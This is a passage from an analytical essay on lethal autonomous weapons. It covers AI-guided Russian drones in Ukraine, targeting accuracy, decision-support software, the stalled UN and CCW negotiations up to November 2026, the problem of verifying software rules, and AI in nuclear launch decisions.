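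Wreckage is better evidence of autonomy than video because it can show whether a drone had an antenna, which it would need for a radio link to a pilot. In April 2026 Bondar judged that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive for 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. Observers also saw V2Us select targets independently and use visual markings on the drones to fly in coordinated groups. Russia kept using them although they had caused civilian casualties.

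The July 2026 attack on Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented case. Kramer (2026) reports the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick its exact target there, most likely a propane tank, from what it had learned to recognize. It hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48.

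The drone was a Molniya, the same cheap type that normally follows a target chosen by its operator. The investigators' case that this one was different has several parts, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- They carried Jetson Orin minicomputers, made by the American chip company Nvidia, which cost a few hundred dollars.
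- The Russians had not encrypted the minicomputer. Its memory held images of the terrain, for navigation, and code that showed which types of object the drone had learned to attack.

The code is the most important evidence, because a missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering by radio, which is also true of a drone that flies to fixed coordinates. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, which weakens it. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

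Bondar told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed they were the first deaths of any kind that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's narrower claim is safer because the V2U had already been in combat, and a soldier killed by one at the front might never appear in any public record.

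The day after the attack, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said that Russia had begun adding AI to ordinary Molniya drones. According to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he thought Russia would eventually do the same with the Shahed, its long-range attack drone.

Most AI in the war still works on targets that people have chosen. Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* describes one such system, which has passed combat tests. An operator watches the incoming Shaheds, selects one and authorizes the attack. An interceptor drone then flies to it and homes in by itself. Fedorov said 95% of the process is automated, but the remaining 5% includes choosing the target. Both armies have probably crossed the line that Russell described, but only in tests and limited deployments, and later than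 he thought.

His other claim, that such a weapon is "a graduate-student project", now looks more accurate about cost than about difficulty. The computer now costs a few hundred dollars, but Ukrainian companies had still not produced a dependable autonomous weapon by early 2025, even though they had strong reasons to hurry and real combat footage to train on.

### How accurate the weapons are

Kallenborn told Adam that accuracy depends on the sensor. A weapon that homes in on powerful radar signals can compare them with a library of known ones. This works fairly well because a child walking down the street isn't carrying a high-powered radar. A weapon that relies on a camera is "much, much more prone to error". Most image recognition uses neural networks, and researchers have shown that tiny changes to a picture can make such a network confuse an aircraft with a dog.

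This is a good argument about identifying the target, but attacks can go wrong in other ways. A radar signal does not show who is standing beside the transmitter. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone hit a wall before it reached any target, so recognizing propane tanks more reliably would not have saved the three people. The cheap drones to which both armies are now adding AI depend mainly on cameras, the sensor Kallenborn trusts less.

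In 2007 the UK military hastily redesigned its autonomous Brimstone missile before using it in Afghanistan, because of fears that it might mistake a bus full of schoolchildren for a truckload of insurgents. The missile had not made this mistake, so the case shows what officers feared but doesn't show how often such errors happen. It also shows the limits of recognizing shapes, since the important difference between the two vehicles is who is inside.

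Armies also try to deceive each other's software. CSIS describes inflatable tanks, fake artillery and camouflage on both sides in Ukraine, and says that fog, snow, darkness and dense cities make recognition even harder. It also reports that AI can spot some decoys that fool the human eye. Each side changes its disguises and the other has to retrain its software on new images, so good results from one month may not hold the next. The distance at which drones recognize targets has grown from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions.

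Adam's evidence that AI can outperform people came from outside the battlefield. In 2020, an AI model beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a series of simulated dogfights. In 2022, Chinese military researchers said that an AI-flown drone had outmanoeuvred an aircraft flown remotely by a person and reached a position from which it could have shot the other aircraft down. Both contests tested flying against a single opponent already identified as the enemy, so the AI did not have to distinguish a target from a bystander. The Chinese result was also reported by the military that ran the test, and the human pilot may have been at a disadvantage because they were flying from the ground.

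In 2024 Adam found little data from real battles, because armies don't publish it. Some figures are now available. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. If each attempt is independent, an army needs on average five to ten drones for one to reach its target at the lower rates, and fewer than 1.5 at the higher ones. This roughly matches CSIS's account of use in practice, where one or two drones are now often enough for a task that used to take eight or nine.

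But these figures come from a study based on interviews with the people who make and use the drones, and "success" can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. They measure whether a drone arrives where someone sent it, not how often software that chooses its own target chooses wrongly. The argument about civilian casualties depends on that error rate.

Even the army that launches the drones may find that error rate hard to establish. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon without a data link may leave no video or operator's log. Near Bakhmut, the Ukrainians had to send other drones to find out what the first ones had hit.

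It is also unclear what AI weapons should be compared with. Some experts told Kramer that armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because an ordinary artillery shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. An AI drone could well be safer for civilians than a shell but more dangerous than a drone with a careful pilot. AI drones in Ukraine are mostly replacing piloted ones, so piloted drones are the more relevant comparison there.

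### Software that suggests targets

In September 2023, Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, told a parliamentary inquiry that the British military was comparing autonomous systems with non-autonomous ones in its testing. His example of a non-autonomous system was the "old-fashioned system of having ten imagery analysts looking at the same thing". Software that replaces those analysts is a decision-support system.

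Nature turned to this kind of software in March 2026, with Jones's story on the Iran war and the editorial that called for a halt. Jones wrote in a blog post about the story that AI was being used in the attack on Iran, as well as in Ukraine and Gaza. According to Small Wars Journal, AI may help the US military detect, identify and rank targets, but a person makes the final decision to attack. The best-known American programme of this kind is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone footage with software.

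The main appeal of these systems is speed, and jamming has little to do with it. Their accuracy is open to the same doubts as the drones', since both depend on object-recognition software, but with these systems a person may still catch a mistake.

Jones's post also describes a dispute over who decides how armies may use AI. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the defence department, was insisting that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". This caused trouble with Anthropic, which already supplied the military, and with possible new suppliers, including OpenAI, xAI and Google. The concerns were mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous lethal weapons in the future.

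The law on autonomous weapons is uncertain, so it is unclear how much the phrase "any lawful use" permits. Jones notes that many people consider fully autonomous lethal weapons already illegal, but calls this disputable. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Small Wars Journal criticizes it for leaving some doubt about what is appropriate. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, which is its own policy. A company that accepts "any lawful use" therefore largely lets the customer decide whether its software may choose whom to kill.

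A company that refuses can keep its own software out of such weapons, to the extent that the contract is enforceable, but the military can turn to a competitor. Contracts also don't restrict buyers who have no dealings with the company. Nvidia told Kramer that it does not sell its minicomputers in Russia, but they are widely available from resellers.

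## Whether states can agree on rules and enforce them

Nature's feature of April 2024 was fairly hopeful about a treaty. The UN General Assembly had passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons the previous December and put the subject on its agenda for September 2024. Experts told Adam that this gave states their first realistic route to action, after a decade of little progress in the CCW. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human oversight. Docherty thought a treaty might be possible in three years. Separately, the United States was promoting voluntary guidelines on military AI, and in March 2024 it hosted the first full meeting of the countries that had endorsed them.

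### What each forum can do

The CCW is a framework to which its members add protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. There are five so far, including one from 1995 that bans blinding lasers. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a new protocol, a mandate to start negotiating one, or even the agenda of a meeting. Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that a handful of military powers had repeatedly used this rule to stop negotiations on a binding text. In November 2023 the members agreed only to spend up to 20 days over the next two years formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without saying what kind.

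The consensus rule lets Russia stop the other members from adopting a CCW protocol, even though a protocol applies only to the states that accept it and Russia could let one pass and then stay out. Supporters of the CCW accept the rule because the main military powers are all members, and a protocol they agreed to would cover the armies most likely to use the weapons.

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. Its resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations, but it can also call a conference to write a treaty. It did this for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban that Docherty worked on. The ban binds only the states that joined it, and no nuclear-armed state has. Governments can also negotiate outside the UN. When the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions, Norway started the "Oslo Process", which produced a treaty banning them in 2008. The United States and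 Russia have not joined that treaty.

### The votes since 2023

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft resolution before the full Assembly does. In 2023 the committee approved the first text on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. Russia's delegate said the text sought to undermine the work of the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The text acknowledged the CCW's expert group, but a second forum would weaken Russia's veto.

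A year later the committee voted 161 to 3 for a further resolution, with 13 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 2 December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). The resolution set up informal talks in New York in 2025, open to non-governmental organizations as well as states, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Docherty had told Adam that a strong vote would probably lead to a UN working group. Informal talks were a weaker result because participants did not have to produce a text.

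In November 2025 another resolution received 156 votes. Vision of Humanity, a publication of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Russia, Israel and the United States voted against it and that China abstained. Support had slipped only slightly since 2023. The important change was the American vote against, since the United States had neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained on it.

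Voluntary agreements lost support from the major powers too. Since 2023, summits on the responsible military use of AI have produced non-binding declarations. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the one agreed in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, as Hiebert recounts in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States, China, Russia and Israel all refused. Their refusal to sign even a non-binding declaration suggests that binding force is not the main obstacle to agreement.

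### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's expert group finished its work in Geneva at the start of September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreement made progress on the long dispute over definitions, although critics considered the group's report heavily watered down. The Review Conference opened on 16 November and had to decide what to do next.

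Ireland led a group of 50 states that wanted a strict mandate to negotiate. Under its plan, experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol by the end of the year, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico supported the call, but Britain did not. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, also formally proposed opening negotiations. About 100 states favoured binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

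Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. The American government largely preferred to let each state control its own weapons under the existing law of war. This has some logic, since that law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But it lets each army judge whether its own software is good enough, and it does little about the accountability gap that worries Docherty.

A procedural dispute took up the conference's first day. Russia objected to the practice of letting observer organizations speak, above all the European Union, and blocked the agenda. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says that the states never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week.

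*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies also reported the main concession. The table shows how the text changed.

| When | What the text would have states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
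| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
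| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised it to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. It also objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", although the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". The other states dropped both terms, and the work is to take place in 2027 and 2028.

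The verb may matter less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. But that mandate named a convention, whereas the Geneva mandate names an "instrument", which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a guide to good practice. By 2:00 on Saturday the promise of a binding text was already gone, though the word "negotiate" remained.

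### Two readings of the result

The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the states had agreed to start developing an international instrument. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he said the process should determine which weapons the law of war already forbids, and which it permits but states could regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", but granted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes her alongside campaigners, who were much less pleased. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were putting the problem off for two more years. Max Tegmark, who had hosted Russell's discussion of a compromise in 2019, complained that they had only agreed to talk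 for a fourteenth year.

Thöni has some support in the new mandate, which covers the instrument itself, while the 2023 mandate covered "elements" of one. But the campaigners are right about the more important point. States must still adopt the result by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Two more years of drafting will produce binding rules only if one or both of them change their minds, and neither gave any sign of that in Geneva.

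The majority could therefore negotiate outside the CCW, and Løvold thinks it must. Rauf, more cautiously, expects the states most committed to binding rules to consider something like the Oslo Process if the next two years produce nothing, but he says this depends on their political will. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait, because they can say the CCW is still working on an instrument.

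A treaty made elsewhere could set a standard and make the weapons less acceptable, as Human Rights Watch hopes. It would not bind the United States or Russia, which has already used drones that appear to choose their own targets. Bhuta's objection that some states would refuse a ban has held up well so far. But those states have also refused milder rules, which gives little support to his hope that they would accept regulation.

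### The forecasts of 2024

States did not meet the target Guterres set for them. Stop Killer Robots quotes him in October 2023 calling on states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". Some later press reports describe the goal as only starting negotiations by 2026, but states did not do that either.

Docherty's three years run until April 2027. The CCW will then be only a few months into its new work, so a treaty from that forum by then is practically impossible. Another forum would have to start and finish negotiations within about five months. That pace has a precedent, since states negotiated the nuclear ban between March and July 2017, but nobody has called a negotiating conference on autonomous weapons.

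She also told Adam that negotiations "move relatively quickly" once they start. This remains untested because no negotiations have started since. The 2017 talks were quick partly because the nuclear-armed states stayed away and most of the governments that attended wanted a ban. In the CCW, by contrast, the main opponents take part and can veto an agreement. Her experience is therefore a better guide to how fast a treaty might progress outside the CCW, and she underestimated how long states would take to leave it.

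### Checking software

Kallenborn doubts that inspectors could enforce a ban even if states agreed on one. He told Adam that the "trust but verify" approach suits nuclear weapons much better than AI.

Nuclear inspection works by accounting for a physical material. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. IAEA inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras, then look for discrepancies. The agency assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a first bomb. Producing that much takes a reactor and a plant to process the fuel, and both are hard to hide.

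Software has none of these properties. A drone that waits for an operator to approve each target may carry the same camera, computer and recognition program as one that attacks without approval. Kallenborn says the difference could be "a couple lines of code". An army could delete those lines before an inspection and restore them afterwards, so an inspection would show only what software was on the drone that day. An update could also change thousands of drones at once.

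Kallenborn instead suggests examining weapons after they have been used. Armies will shoot some down and capture others, and can then read their code. Ukrainian investigators have since done much the same with the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia.

An examination like this can establish what a weapon was able to do. If a drone has no means of receiving commands and its software picks targets by type, nobody could have approved the individual target after launch. A drone that has a working radio and can switch between modes is a harder case. The code would show that it could attack by itself, but only a log could show whether it did so on that flight or an operator clicked on the target first. The wreckage also cannot show what the commander knew about the area, which matters for deciding whether the attack was lawful.

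The evidence is also easy to lose. Loitering munitions destroy themselves when they succeed, so investigators mostly get the ones that failed. A state that had signed a ban would have good reason to encrypt the memory or make it erase itself, which the Russians apparently did not do. And the side that captures a weapon is usually the enemy of the side that built it, so it could plant or alter the code. Neutral experts would need early access to the wreckage and a record of everyone who had handled it. Examining captured weapons would also not detect those that an army had built secretly and not yet used.

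The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed another method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Armies would prove that people controlled their attacks by keeping a record of what the operator saw and ordered in each one. They would then give a treaty organization a cryptographic hash of each record, a short string of characters computed from it. The hash reveals nothing about the record's contents, but even a small change to the record would produce a different hash. If someone later questioned an attack, the army could hand over the record, and the organization could use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten it.

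This answers part of Kallenborn's objection, because inspectors no longer have to find a few hidden lines of code. If an army has no record for a suspicious attack, that is evidence against it. The method still requires the army to cooperate, and someone has to notice the attack and trace it to that army. Russell's air gap would physically separate a drone's computer from its firing circuit. Inspectors can check for a missing wire more easily than for missing code, but they would need access to the drones, and an army could rewire them later, although that takes longer than a software update.

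States have banned weapons without providing for inspections, with mixed results. Armies have largely avoided the blinding lasers banned by a CCW protocol, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the 1972 convention against them. Autonomous weapons look more like biological weapons in this respect, because armies at war already have strong reasons to want them. Weak verification is a reason to expect cheating, but a ban could still stop companies from openly mass-producing autonomous weapons for export, which is what concerns Russell most.

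### AI and nuclear launch

Russell told Adam that governments nearly agree on keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Even countries that generally oppose controls, including the United States and China, have indicated as much. Britain, France and the United States committed to human control in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

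Russia did not take part in either statement, and Adam describes the country as more circumspect. It is widely thought to have revived Perimetr, a cold-war system that, according to the feature, could in theory launch a first nuclear strike on the West with no human oversight. That description is misleading. The Soviet Union designed Perimetr to retaliate after an attack had killed its leaders. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the arms race, the journalist David Hoffman writes that the leadership would have to activate the system in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leaders, a few officers in a bunker would decide whether to launch. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version but did not build it.

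Perimetr arguably makes war less likely, because a leader who is sure that the country can retaliate after his death has less reason to launch at once on a warning that may be false. But officers who have lost contact with the capital and see the system reporting nuclear explosions would be under great pressure to believe it. They would be in the loop but have little means of checking its reports. The same problem would arise if AI analysed the warnings that reach a president, and a pledge that covers only the launch decision would not prevent it.

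By late 2026 the near agreement had not become a treaty. A global commission of experts recommended in September 2025 that states bar AI from ever authorizing a nuclear strike, and its advice fed into the declaration that the United States, China and Russia declined to sign in Spain. Their refusal does not show that they reject this point, since the declaration covered much else. In July 2026 Nobel laureates and other experts meeting near Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, called their declaration a useful starting point whose value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules.

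Such a treaty would be easier to agree on than a ban on autonomous drones, because no army depends on automatic nuclear launch to win the war it is fighting now. It would probably be harder to verify. Soldiers capture drones at the front every day, but no nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors read the software in its command bunkers.
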